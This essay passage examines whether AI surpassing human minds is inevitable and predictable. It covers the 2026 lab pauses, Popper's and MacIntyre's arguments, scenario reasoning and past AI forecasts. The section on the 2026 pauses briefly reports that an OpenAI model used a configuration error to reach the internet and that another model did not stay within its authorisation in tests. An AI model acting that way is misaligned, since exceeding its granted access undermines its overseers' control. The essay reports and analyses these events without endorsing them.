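If people refuse to build AI+ until 2060, Kurzweil's date of 2045 is wrong, but AI+ may still come later. Even a ban that will probably collapse eventually can make a predicted date wrong. Suppose the United States and China ban the research this year, the ban works while it lasts, and it has a 2 per cent chance of collapsing each year. The ban then has a 68 per cent chance of surviving the 19 years to 2045, but only a 13 per cent chance of surviving a century.

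No refusal so far can disprove the claim that a technology will come eventually, and the same is true of Bostrom's conjecture. But the record does show that people can delay a valuable technology after it becomes possible. Delaying machines that surpass human minds could change the outcome if people used the time to learn how to control them.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement which warned that automated AI research might outrun people's ability to understand or control its results. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They said that the means to control the pace of automated AI research did not yet exist, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them, but they did not yet ask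 anyone to slow down.

In September OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models after one of them used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. It also shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorisation in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. By then teams of AI agents had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's defences, and the company said it had fixed them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses in a review earlier in the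 year, and had not verified that OpenAI had fixed them.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies and for cooperation within the industry and between countries. Within nine hours the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Yet in February Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026), so a pause by Anthropic could slow the race a little but could not end it.

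President Trump rejected the call within two days, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump sees AI as a contest with China, that Congress is divided, and that significant legislation looks unlikely before a major incident. Borretti had argued that AI companies have too little political power to resist regulation, but in September the companies were asking for restraint and the president refused.

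On 30 November, Anthropic went further and postponed the first and most expensive stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* The company also promised that for 14 days after training a model more capable than any before, it would not use that model to improve the capabilities of later ones. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), smaller experiments continue, but Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

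These refusals are real but short. If METR's time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, 11 days is about a tenth of the doubling time and six weeks is about two-fifths. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is still racing towards superintelligence and thereby encourages others to race.

Amodei doesn't think voluntary measures are enough either. He wants Congress to require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and to allow a ban on training models above certain capability levels without adequate safeguards. OpenAI's leaders proposed limiting how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence and raising the limit as safety methods improve. UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, a longer Chinese version of the same article, reports that OpenAI would rather give up superintelligence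 than create it at the cost of human control. But OpenAI did not explain what the government's role should be or what would happen to a company that exceeded the limit.

Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, rejects the call to slow down, and his company would sell fewer chips if others trained fewer models. Some of those who want a slowdown also stand to gain from one, because each new model costs more than the last and investors want a profit. That self-interest would make a joint pause easier to keep. But a court might treat competitors who agree to slow down as a cartel, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal.

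## The argument that such a future cannot be predicted

Predictions that AI companies will go back to racing after a six-week delay, or that governments will restrain them, are forecasts about people. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can make such forecasts scientifically over long periods, because history depends on discoveries that nobody has made yet. If he was right, nobody can know that machines will surpass human minds, or that they never will.

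### Popper's argument

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper attacked the idea that history follows laws which social scientists can discover and use to foretell its course. He called this idea historicism, and dedicated the book to the victims of fascists and communists who had believed in it. (Elsewhere he also rejected moral futurism, the view that whatever is going to prevail is thereby right.) In the preface he reduced his refutation to five steps:

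1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the course of history.
4. So there can be no science of history that makes predictions as theoretical physics does.
5. So historicists are attempting something impossible.

Popper defended the second step by imagining a predictor, either a scientist or a calculating machine, that tries to work out today what it will discover next year. To do so, it has to go through the reasoning that leads to the discovery, and by the end it has made the discovery early rather than predicted it. The same is true of a whole society of predictors. A superintelligence might foresee everything that human physicists would find next year, but it would then have made those discoveries itself, and it still couldn't foresee its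 own future discoveries.

The third step is too strong, because knowledge can influence history without determining all of it. A demographer can estimate how many twenty-year-olds a country will have in ten years, since they have already been born. Popper accepted this. He claimed only that we can't predict history to the extent that new knowledge affects it, and he thought economists could still predict what would happen under stated conditions. But this concession does little to support forecasts of machine intelligence, which depend heavily on new knowledge unless existing methods are enough.

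An article in Mises Wire on Popper's argument mentions the objection that Marx described tendencies and never made unconditional predictions. Chalmers can't use the same defence. He forecasts superintelligence only "absent defeaters", but failure to make a necessary discovery isn't a defeater in his sense. It would make his forecast false, so Popper's objection applies. Chalmers's best reply is the argument from brain emulation. Copying a brain would take far better scanners and a great deal of biology, but it might not take a new theory of intelligence.

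### Laws and trends

Popper also accused historicists of confusing laws with trends. A law holds wherever its conditions are met, whereas a trend belongs to a particular place and period and lasts only as long as the conditions that sustain it. For example, a ball dropped from a roof falls faster every second. That trend ends when the ball hits the pavement, although the law of gravity still holds there.

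Popper's example was population growth, which he said could continue for centuries and then change within a decade. When his book appeared, the growth of the world's population was accelerating. The growth rate peaked in the 1960s at more than 2 per cent a year and has since fallen below 1 per cent.

In Popper's terms, Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is a trend. It also describes a single history, and Popper thought that observing one process could not reveal how it would continue. His example, quoted on the website Farnam Street, is that someone who had watched only one caterpillar, however carefully, couldn't know that it would turn into a butterfly. Biologists know because they have seen other caterpillars, but nobody has seen another planet where life built computers. Kurzweil has better evidence for computing alone, where one method has replaced another four times.

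Popper accepted that if we can say what sustains a trend, we can predict that it will continue while those conditions last. He complained that historicists rarely ask what the conditions are and can't imagine them changing. The growth of METR's time horizon, for instance, depends on investors' money, a supply of advanced chips, enough electricity, further improvements in training and governments that allow all this. Suppose the trend needs all five and each independently has a 98 per cent chance of lasting through each year. It then has a 90 per cent chance of surviving one year but only a 15 per cent chance of surviving the 19 years to 2045. These figures are invented, but they show how someone can reasonably trust a trend for next year and distrust it for Kurzweil's date.

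### MacIntyre's four sources of unpredictability

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre took Popper's argument further in *After Virtue* (1981). To explain why social scientists had found no laws like those of physics, he identified four permanent sources of unpredictability in human affairs: new concepts, unmade decisions, strategic behaviour and accidents.

MacIntyre borrowed an example from Popper to argue that no one can predict the invention of a new concept. In the Stone Age, someone predicts that a person will invent the wheel within ten years. A friend asks what a wheel is. The forecaster describes a rim, a hub and spokes, and realises he has just invented it. MacIntyre restricted the claim to radically new concepts, because people can easily predict a new combination of familiar ones. Jules Verne could write about flying machines because his readers already knew about birds and machines.

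A machine that surpasses human minds is a new combination of this kind, which is why Butler could describe one in 1863. But he couldn't have described how to train a neural network without inventing much of modern computer science. This source of unpredictability applies to the methods more than to the goal. It still makes dates hard to predict, because nobody can say how long it will take to find a method that nobody can yet describe.

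MacIntyre also tried to derive the limit from mathematics. In 1936 the logician Alonzo Church proved that no mechanical procedure can determine, for every statement of arithmetic, whether it is provable. MacIntyre inferred that no program could pick out even some of the unproved statements that mathematicians would prove in the next ten years. That doesn't follow, because a program doesn't have to be right about every statement to pick out some that will be proved.

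Another difficulty is that people can't predict a choice they haven't yet made, because settling on an answer would be making the choice. Someone else may be able to predict it, but that observer also has decisions to make and doesn't know how they will affect the first person. For example, Amodei can't predict whether he will extend Anthropic's delay in January if he hasn't decided. Altman may know him well enough to guess, but what OpenAI does in the meantime could change Amodei's mind, and Altman may not have decided that either. MacIntyre's reasoning is weaker for observers without influence. A retired engineer who keeps a forecast private doesn't have to allow for its effect on anyone, although publishing it could change people's behaviour.

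Rivals also try to predict one another while making themselves hard to predict. MacIntyre described a computer simulation of the Vietnam War that Jeffrey Milstein and William Mitchell built in 1968. The simulation relied on official American figures, some of which the military had falsified, and the Tet offensive then upset its predictions. Forecasters of AI have similar trouble getting good information. Anthropic kept most of the best evidence out of METR's report, and governments hide far more from each other.

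Worse, people often don't know which game they are playing. MacIntyre pointed out that a moderately good player can win a board game of the Battle of Gettysburg for the Confederates, although Robert E. Lee, a much better general, lost the real battle. The player knows from the start which units will fight, where and when, whereas Lee didn't even know that this was the battle he was about to fight. A model of the AI race in which two countries each choose to build or refrain has the same defect, because it fixes the players and their moves in advance. A model that cast companies as the racers and governments as the regulators would have reversed their actual roles in September 2026.

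Accidents are the last source of unpredictability. King William III of England died after his horse stumbled on a molehill, which no adviser could have foreseen. An earthquake in Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, could delay the training of new models by months or years. Most accidents cast more doubt on a predicted date than on the claim that machines will eventually surpass us. If a leading researcher falls ill, others will still be working on the same problem. The exceptions are disasters large enough to end research permanently.

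Better forecasting machines would not remove these limits. MacIntyre imagined computers that competed, cooperated and made decisions, and argued that they would be unpredictable in all four ways even if every electrical event inside them had a known cause. Like us, they could not foresee their own new concepts.

MacIntyre didn't think that everything was unpredictable. People keep to timetables, and many statistical regularities hold even though nobody can explain them. One of his examples is that assigning more qualified scientists to a well-defined problem makes an early solution more likely. AI companies are doing something very similar when they assign machines as well as people to research problems. He concluded that the best generalisations about society should begin with words such as "characteristically and for the most part". The forecast that AI research will go on producing more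 capable machines is quite reasonable with that qualification, but a claim of inevitability can't include it because it allows no exceptions.

### Foreseeing a solution without knowing it

Vinge would have agreed with much of what this says about methods. He was more certain that the singularity would happen than about how it would happen. Fisher and Severini recount that in 1983, ten years before his best-known paper, he wrote that the process leading to the singularity "cannot yet be predicted" but that this was "not important".

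We can sometimes predict, without contradiction, *that* someone will know something even though we can't predict *what* they will know. Suppose a thief wants to open a bicycle lock with four dials of ten digits each, and can try one combination every five seconds. There are 10,000 combinations, so he will know the right one within 14 hours, though he can't say now what it is. If Popper's second step denies that such predictions are possible, it is false.

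The thief can be confident because his method covers every possibility and he knows how long each attempt takes. Large scientific projects are sometimes almost as predictable. When the Human Genome Project began in 1990, biologists already knew how to read DNA and mainly had to do it faster and more cheaply. They planned to finish in 15 years and announced completion after 13.

Controlled nuclear fusion is a goal without a proven method. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that someone would find a way to control fusion energy within two decades. He had good reason to think it possible, because fusion powers the Sun and the United States had already set off a hydrogen bomb. More than 70 years later, no fusion power station sells electricity. AI forecasters can point to the human brain as Bhabha could point to the Sun. The brain is strong evidence that intelligence is physically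 possible, but we can't infer from it how long people will take to build intelligence by other means.

When the method is uncertain, a long run of failures can also be a reason to doubt that success will ever come, rather than a sign that it is near. If the thief knows that the lock works and has tried 9,000 of the 10,000 combinations, he can be sure of opening it within the next 1,000. But if he thought at the start that there was a 20 per cent chance the lock was jammed and would never open, he should raise that chance to 71 per cent after 9,000 failures.

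Machine intelligence is somewhere between the genome and fusion. For tasks with answers that a computer can check, companies have repeatedly made progress by using reinforcement learning with more computing power, which justifies some confidence in further gains over the next year or two. Nobody has shown that any method works as well for judgement, such as choosing a direction for research, and METR found that models were still poor at designing evaluations of AI systems. Skill at checkable tasks might carry over to judgement, in which case the present method would be enough, but confidence like Vinge's would require evidence that it does.

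Those who deny that machines will surpass us need evidence too. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting power from atoms as "moonshine", nine years before the first nuclear reactor ran. O'Shaughnessy (2023) made a better case for doubt in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*. He wrote that nobody could prove or disprove that superintelligence would exist, and that many trends in machine learning had been short-lived. But he also thought companies would need new breakthroughs for more data and computing to keep producing gains at the same pace. Engineers soon got large gains by using reinforcement learning to teach models to reason at length. That may count as a breakthrough, but it was no easier to predict that it would come than that it wouldn't. If we can't predict discoveries, we also can't predict that progress will stop for lack of them.

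### Possibilities instead of probabilities

In *What's the worst case?*, the philosopher Gregor Betz (2010) proposes a way to plan for the future without predicting it. He starts from a distinction made by the economist Frank Knight. Under certainty we know what will happen, under risk we know only the probabilities, and under uncertainty we know only what may happen. Betz argues that when we can't estimate probabilities reliably, we should try to establish what is possible, meaning what is consistent with our current knowledge.

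Betz writes about climate and energy, but the mistakes he lists in *Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning* (2016) are easy to make about AI. One is to treat a count of scenarios as a probability. Two researchers had collected 162 scenarios for the world's energy supply and inferred that some renewable sources were more likely than others to become important. Betz objects that nobody had drawn those scenarios at random from all possible futures. Similarly, if seven out of ten published models of AI progress projected superintelligence by 2040, that would not make its probability 70 per cent, because the models might share the same mistaken assumption.

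Another mistake, which he calls the guru fallacy, is to take probabilities from experts without checking that they have relevant experience. No expert has seen a civilisation build a superintelligence. A good record of forecasting test scores would be some evidence of a forecaster's skill, but it wouldn't show that they could judge an event of that kind.

Deciding what is possible also poses a dilemma, which Betz (2009) describes in *Varieties of Possibility*. If we count only the futures that someone has shown to be possible, we may overlook dangers. In 2001, for example, the UN's climate panel based its range for future sea levels on models that left out an important cause, the melting of the polar ice sheets. If we instead count every future that nobody has refuted, the range may become too wide to be useful. Betz proposes reporting both sets of futures separately.

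Physics refutes forecasts of machine intelligence that involve an endless series of doublings within four years. Superintelligence by 2035 and a centuries-long halt in progress haven't been refuted, but nobody has described either in enough detail to show that it is consistent with everything we know. To show that machines will inevitably surpass us, someone would have to refute every future in which they don't, including futures nobody has thought of. Betz makes a similar point about the particle collider at CERN. Physicists argued that no consistent theory allowed it to produce black holes that would swallow the Earth. Betz agrees that the collider is presumably safe, but adds that refuting every proposed theory doesn't refute those nobody has proposed yet.

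He also separates what is possible from what someone can bring about. For example, the number of Sun-like stars in our galaxy may be even, but nobody can make it even. A believable story in which the United States and China both give up superintelligence shows that this might happen, which is enough to cast doubt on eventual inevitability. To argue against practical inevitability, Borretti needs to show that the two governments could make it happen if they tried, and the story doesn't show that.

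If forecasters give up probabilities and say only that superintelligence is possible in 2030 and possible in 2300, a government can't tell how urgently to prepare. It may then choose whichever future suits it. In 2015, for example, auditors estimated that dismantling Germany's nuclear power stations would cost between 29.9 and 77.4 billion euros. The operators had set aside 38.3 billion, and the responsible minister concluded that this was enough. Betz criticises him for considering only the convenient part of the range.

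Philosophers of climate science disagree about how often we should give up probabilities. Corey Dethier, in *Against possibilist interpretations of climate models* (2023), argues that the objections to probabilities justify, at most, deciding case by case whether to use them. Katzav, in *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science*, replies that scientists usually can't tell how far a climate model's past successes support its uncertain predictions, because their main way of finding out is to use the model itself. For AI, it seems right to decide case by case. Forecasters can test a probability for next year's time horizon within months and correct their method if it fails, but they have no comparable check on a probability for 2045, so Katzav's worry applies fully to it.

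### Three questions that engineers can't settle alone

The political scientists Fisher and Severini think this is why technical experts disagree so much about AI. In a January 2025 paper, they divide the experts into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and sceptics. They argue that the two camps disagree more about history and philosophy than about the machines. Three questions divide them: whether non-biological intelligence is possible and we could recognise it, what time frame suits technological prediction, and whether technical change will accelerate, keep a steady pace or stall.

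Fisher and Severini suggest that machines may be unable to pick out what matters in a situation without a rule for every case, a difficulty known as the frame problem. At least if we judge intelligence by behaviour, the AI results of 2025 and 2026 are good evidence that this problem is not a fatal obstacle in software. In the spring of 2025, the longest tasks that leading models could complete half the time took skilled people an hour or two. By November 2026, the longest such tasks took people about a working week. A model can't finish a week's work on a large program unless it can usually tell which parts of the program matter.

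The same results largely fail to answer another objection. The economist Daron Acemoglu, whom Fisher and Severini quote, argued that where nobody has good information about the desired outcome, machines have to learn from what people do and so won't do better than people. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks avoids this problem because a computer can check which outcomes are good. Acemoglu's argument concerns tasks that can't be checked this way, and the models' failure to design useful evaluations is what he would expect. None of these results shows whether machines understand what they are doing, which was Searle's concern.

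In Fisher and Severini's simple model, technical progress stalls if bottlenecks grow faster than innovations, stays steady if they grow equally fast, and accelerates if innovations grow faster. They cite work suggesting that research productivity halves about every 13 years, so research effort must grow by about 5.5 per cent a year to keep progress constant. The speed-up that METR recently found at Anthropic suggests that innovations are outpacing bottlenecks in that company's AI research, at least for now. But Fisher and Severini were asking about technology as a whole, including medicine and farming.

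Recent results have helped least with the question of time frames. Kurzweil extends his curve back to the Big Bang, while Acemoglu refused to estimate the effects of AI more than ten years ahead. We can't tell from two years of results whether billions of years of evolution or the past decade is the better guide to 2045. But the choice of time frame matters even within AI, since METR's time horizon doubles much faster if we measure from 2024 than from 2019.

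Fisher and Severini go too far when they claim that anyone who expects human-level AI soon must also believe that technology will keep advancing exponentially. Someone who thinks machines are already close to the human level can expect them to reach it soon even if progress is steady rather than exponential. That person needs a good estimate of the remaining distance, and the engineers' tests are more useful for this than any theory of history.

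## How forecasts of machine intelligence have fared, and whether wishes bend them

Since 1950, forecasters have been predicting when machines will match human intelligence, and many of their dates have passed. Their record helps us decide how much to trust someone who names a year, but it can't show whether machines will ever surpass us.

### Dates that have passed

Here are five well-known forecasts.

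| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing | 1950 | By about 2000, a machine will fool 30 per cent of questioners for five minutes | Missed, though later machines have done it |
| I. J. Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine is more likely than not by 2000 | Missed |
| Vernor Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence will probably arrive between 2005 and 2030 | Open |
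| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 1996 | A singularity will happen by 2021 | Missed |
| Ray Kurzweil | 1999 | A computer will pass the Turing test by 2029 | Open |

Yudkowsky, now a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, was a teenager when he made his forecast. Altman and Musk say that the singularity has happened, but they date it to 2026, so Yudkowsky's forecast was wrong even if they are right. Good's forecast is harder to judge because he gave only a probability. If "more probable than not" meant 60 per cent, he should have expected such forecasts to fail four times in ten, and one miss can't show that his estimate was poor.

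Whether Kurzweil proves right may depend on the version of the Turing test. In the test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Language models have already passed versions with five-minute conversations. But in 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine would pass by 2029 under much harder rules, with each judge spending two hours with each candidate.

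Five forecasts are too few to show a pattern. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a database of 257 predictions that the Singularity Institute had collected, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint when a forecaster gave a range. He had to use judgement because some forecasters meant AI slightly below human level and others meant superintelligence.

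Even experts often gave dates fifty years apart. Of the 62 expert forecasts, 21 (34 per cent) put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 (39 per cent) of the 33 by journalists, writers and other non-experts. The 15 forecasts that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts had added nothing to predictions of when AI would arrive. But most of the dates still lay in the future, so the experts might yet prove more accurate.

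Either self-interest or honest forecasting could explain why "about twenty years" is a popular forecast. Twenty years is soon enough to make a researcher's work seem important, and late enough that nobody can prove the researcher wrong before retirement. But an honest forecaster could also repeat this answer every decade without being mistaken. Suppose human-level AI has a 3.4 per cent chance of arriving each year, however long people have already waited. There is then always an even chance that it will arrive within about twenty years. The real chance has surely changed over time, but a receding date is not by itself a sign of bad faith.

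Armstrong and Sotala attribute the experts' poor performance to the kind of task they face. Experts do best when they make similar judgements repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right. Weather forecasters get that feedback every day, but nobody has ever had it for a prediction of when human-level AI will arrive.

### Kurzweil's marks

Kurzweil has made enough short-range forecasts to give some evidence of his accuracy. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* predicted what the world would be like in 2009, 2019 and later. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) uses the book as one of its five case studies. Kurzweil assessed his own forecasts for 2009 and judged 102 of 108 correct (94 per cent), or 127 of 147 (86 per cent) on another count.

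In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Armstrong divided the book's account of 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. Of the ratings from nine volunteers, 42 per cent were true or weakly true and 46 per cent were false or weakly false. A second group, which he reached through a volunteering website, gave 30 per cent true ratings and 57 per cent false.

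Part of the gap between these marks and Kurzweil's comes from how each side counted. Suppose a forecaster gets ten things right but also describes a device that never appears and makes three more statements about how people will use it. Counting the device as one mistake gives a score of 10 out of 11, or 91 per cent, while counting all four statements gives 10 out of 14, or 71 per cent. Splitting a prediction into separate statements can also help the forecaster. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first statement false and the second true, although anyone could have predicted the second.

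Kurzweil also interpreted his own forecasts more generously than others did. One reader of Armstrong's results noticed that Kurzweil seemed to call something "typical" once it was no longer surprising, and "common" once it was on sale somewhere. The volunteers could make mistakes too, such as marking a forecast false because they hadn't heard of a product that already existed. Because these disagreements are hard to settle, forecasters have good reason to state in advance what would count as success and to let someone else judge the results.

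Armstrong thought even 30 per cent was respectable for forecasts this specific, and called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster who was very poor at assessing himself. That seems fair, although Armstrong had no rival forecasts from 1999 to compare with Kurzweil's.

Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 were less accurate. Armstrong recruited 34 volunteers to rate 105 statements. According to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019*, they rated 12 per cent true, 12 per cent weakly true, 15 per cent weakly false and 52 per cent false, and couldn't decide about the rest. They unanimously rejected five statements, mostly about virtual reality, such as the claim that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images projected into the eye.

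For machine intelligence, which predictions came true matters more than how many did. A reader who went through both sets of predictions found Kurzweil much better on software than on hardware or biology. By 2019 neural networks were in wide use and people could use their phones to translate conversations, which few would have expected in 1999. But manufacturers still made chips from silicon rather than the carbon nanotubes Kurzweil had expected.

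Some of his defenders think he gets the events right but the dates too early. If everything he foresees arrives ten years late, a computer will pass his version of the Turing test in 2039 and the singularity will come in 2055. If everything takes twice as long as he expects, the dates are 2059 (sixty years after his 1999 forecast instead of thirty) and 2085 (eighty years after his 2005 forecast instead of forty). We can't tell from the record for 2009 and 2019 which correction to use, and given recent progress in AI, software may need neither.

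### Forecasts that were too late

Since about 2020, forecasters have often made the opposite mistake, underestimating AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6 per cent. In July 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold-medal standard.

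One surprise can't show that a probability of 8.6 per cent was wrong, but there have been others. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews forecasting methods and their weaknesses. (Language models drafted most of it, and staff at the research organisation RAND directed and checked the work.) It describes how quickly models improved on MMLU, a test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects. When researchers introduced the test in 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 answered about 43 per cent of the questions correctly. Three years later GPT-4 answered 86 per cent, close to the 90 per cent that human experts achieve.

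In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute wrote that recent test results suggested the median expert on its panel was substantially underestimating progress. Forecasters who extended the latest trend did better. Early in the year, Sarma and colleagues noted that if the recent acceleration in METR's time horizon lasted, AI agents could manage week-long projects by late 2026 or early 2027. METR's November results are close to that.

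But people who underestimate test scores may still be right about what machines can do outside a test. Sarma and colleagues cite research in which GPT-4 guessed missing answer options on MMLU correctly 57 per cent of the time, which suggests that it may have seen the questions in training. They also describe a trial in which METR gave experienced programmers AI tools from early 2025. The programmers believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster, but they had become 19 per cent slower. Tools have improved greatly since then, so the result is weak evidence about today's productivity, but it shows that skilled people can overestimate even the present usefulness of AI.

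Good and Yudkowsky expected too much too soon, while the contestants of 2022 expected too little, so we can't correct a forecast by adding a fixed number of years.

### How far current forecasts disagree

Most recent forecasters discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a machine that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Their definitions and dates vary. The table shows the year by which each forecaster gives AGI an even chance of arriving, or the nearest equivalent, with the year of the forecast in brackets.

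| Forecaster | Event | Earlier answer | Later answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2060 (2022) | 2047 (2023) |
| AI Impacts survey | Machines can take over every occupation | 2164 (2022) | 2116 (2023) |
| Metaculus | AGI by the website's own criteria | about 2070 (2020) | October 2032 (July 2026) |
| Ajeya Cotra's model | AI that transforms the economy | about 2050 (2020) | about 2030 (others' update, 2025) |
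| Daniel Kokotajlo | AGI | about 2027 (early 2025) | about 2030 (late 2025) |

AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. The two rows from its survey show how much wording matters. An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could also take over every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 69 years later. AI Impacts asked respondents in both cases to consider what would be feasible and to ignore whether anyone would adopt it, so the gap can't be explained by Sarma and colleagues' suggestion that automating all labour would also require companies to put the machines to work. Perhaps people who think of an occupation imagine the whole job of a surgeon or teacher, and remember difficulties that they overlook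 when they think of separate tasks. Anyone who quotes one date as "what AI researchers expect" should quote the other as well.

The median forecast for AGI on Metaculus, a website that combines the predictions of many volunteers, moved about 37 years closer in about six years. Its users have a good record on short-term questions with clear answers, but its questions must be about events that someone can verify, so its criteria for AGI are easier to meet than most. Cotra's model compares machines with the brain to estimate when enough computing will be available. The result depends heavily on how much computing the brain does, estimates of which differ by factors of ten, a hundred or more.

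Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, moved his forecast the other way. He was the lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research and soon become superintelligent. By the end of that year he expected AGI around 2030. The change was small, but it shows that forecasters who expect AGI soon sometimes move their dates later.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives much later dates. In the spring of 2026, the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The expert's answers together imply very roughly a 40 per cent chance (0.8 × 0.5) by 2050. The panel's definition is demanding, since AGI must outperform 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

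Definitions don't explain all the disagreement. In 2025 the Institute asked its panel whether AI would by 2040 solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of unsolved questions in mathematics. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 per cent or more and another quarter put it at 30 per cent or less, though they were all answering the same question with access to the same published research.

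Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, reach a very low figure without treating any single step as impossible. They entered a contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 between 10 and 45 per cent. AGI here meant machines that could do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. The paper divides the arrival of AGI into ten steps, from inventing the algorithms to avoiding wars and pandemics, and gives each a probability between 16 and 95 per cent. The product of these probabilities is 0.4 per cent.

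They admit that multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a low result. Even if each step had an 80 per cent chance, the product would be only 11 per cent. The method is sound if every step is necessary and each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. A world that had just invented cheap human-level AI would have far more money and talent for making robots and chips, and it is easy to underestimate how much that would raise the chances of the later steps. Their definition also requires robots, which many people's idea of AGI does not.

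Most of the forecast dates in the table have moved closer to the present, and Sarma and colleagues think the agreement between different methods strengthens the signal. It does, but by less than if the methods were independent, because the forecasters follow the same news, often know one another, and can make the same mistakes. A long series of revisions in one direction also suggests that the earlier forecasts were flawed, since a forecaster who can expect to move the date closer next year should already have moved it.

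### The law of the convenient date

Some people suspect that forecasters choose dates they hope to live to see. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, listed colleagues who had publicly predicted that people would one day copy their minds into computers. She found that each expected this to happen around the time he turned seventy. Kelly later gave the name Maes–Garreau law, after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, to the idea that people predict a technology they hope for will arrive at the last moment when they could still benefit from it.

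Armstrong and Sotala tested the Maes-Garreau law on the 55 forecasts in their database for which they could estimate how long the forecaster would live. Only 12 (22 per cent) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly from thirty years before death to thirty years after, nine or ten would have fallen in that range anyway. So the law fails, at least for this group, and Maes's list was probably too short to show anything.

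Hope could still bias forecasts in ways the test doesn't detect. A 40-year-old forecaster who longs to see AI might predict that it will arrive when he is 60 as readily as when he is 80. The earlier date would count as evidence against the law even though the wish had affected it. Detecting this bias would require comparing people who want AI with equally well-informed people who don't. Kurzweil is hard to classify because he was born in 1948 and would be 97 in 2045, his date for the singularity. That date suits him only if medicine keeps him alive for an unusually long time.

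### Experiments on wishful thinking

Psychologists have studied more generally whether wanting something makes people expect it. In the 1932 US presidential election, 93 per cent of Franklin Roosevelt's supporters expected him to win, while 73 per cent of Herbert Hoover's supporters expected Hoover to win. Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, explain that such figures don't prove that wishes influence beliefs, because people may prefer a candidate because they expect him to win, or the same information may make them both like him and expect him to win.

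If a survey showed that people who look forward to superintelligence expect it sooner than others do, wishful thinking would be only one possible explanation. They might look forward to it because they think it is close. Knowing more about recent progress could also have made them both hopeful and confident that it will come soon. Even a group that consistently predicts it too early may just have bad information.

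To separate these possibilities, researchers have to change how much people want an outcome and keep everything else the same. In the best-known experiments, people guess whether the next card from a deck will be a marked one. They predict a marked card more often when it would win them money, although the money can't affect the draw. This result is robust, but researchers have had much less success finding the bias with other tasks. Although the idea that wishes bend expectations is widely known, Krizan and Windschitl described the evidence for it as "surprisingly thin" and the results of direct tests as mixed.

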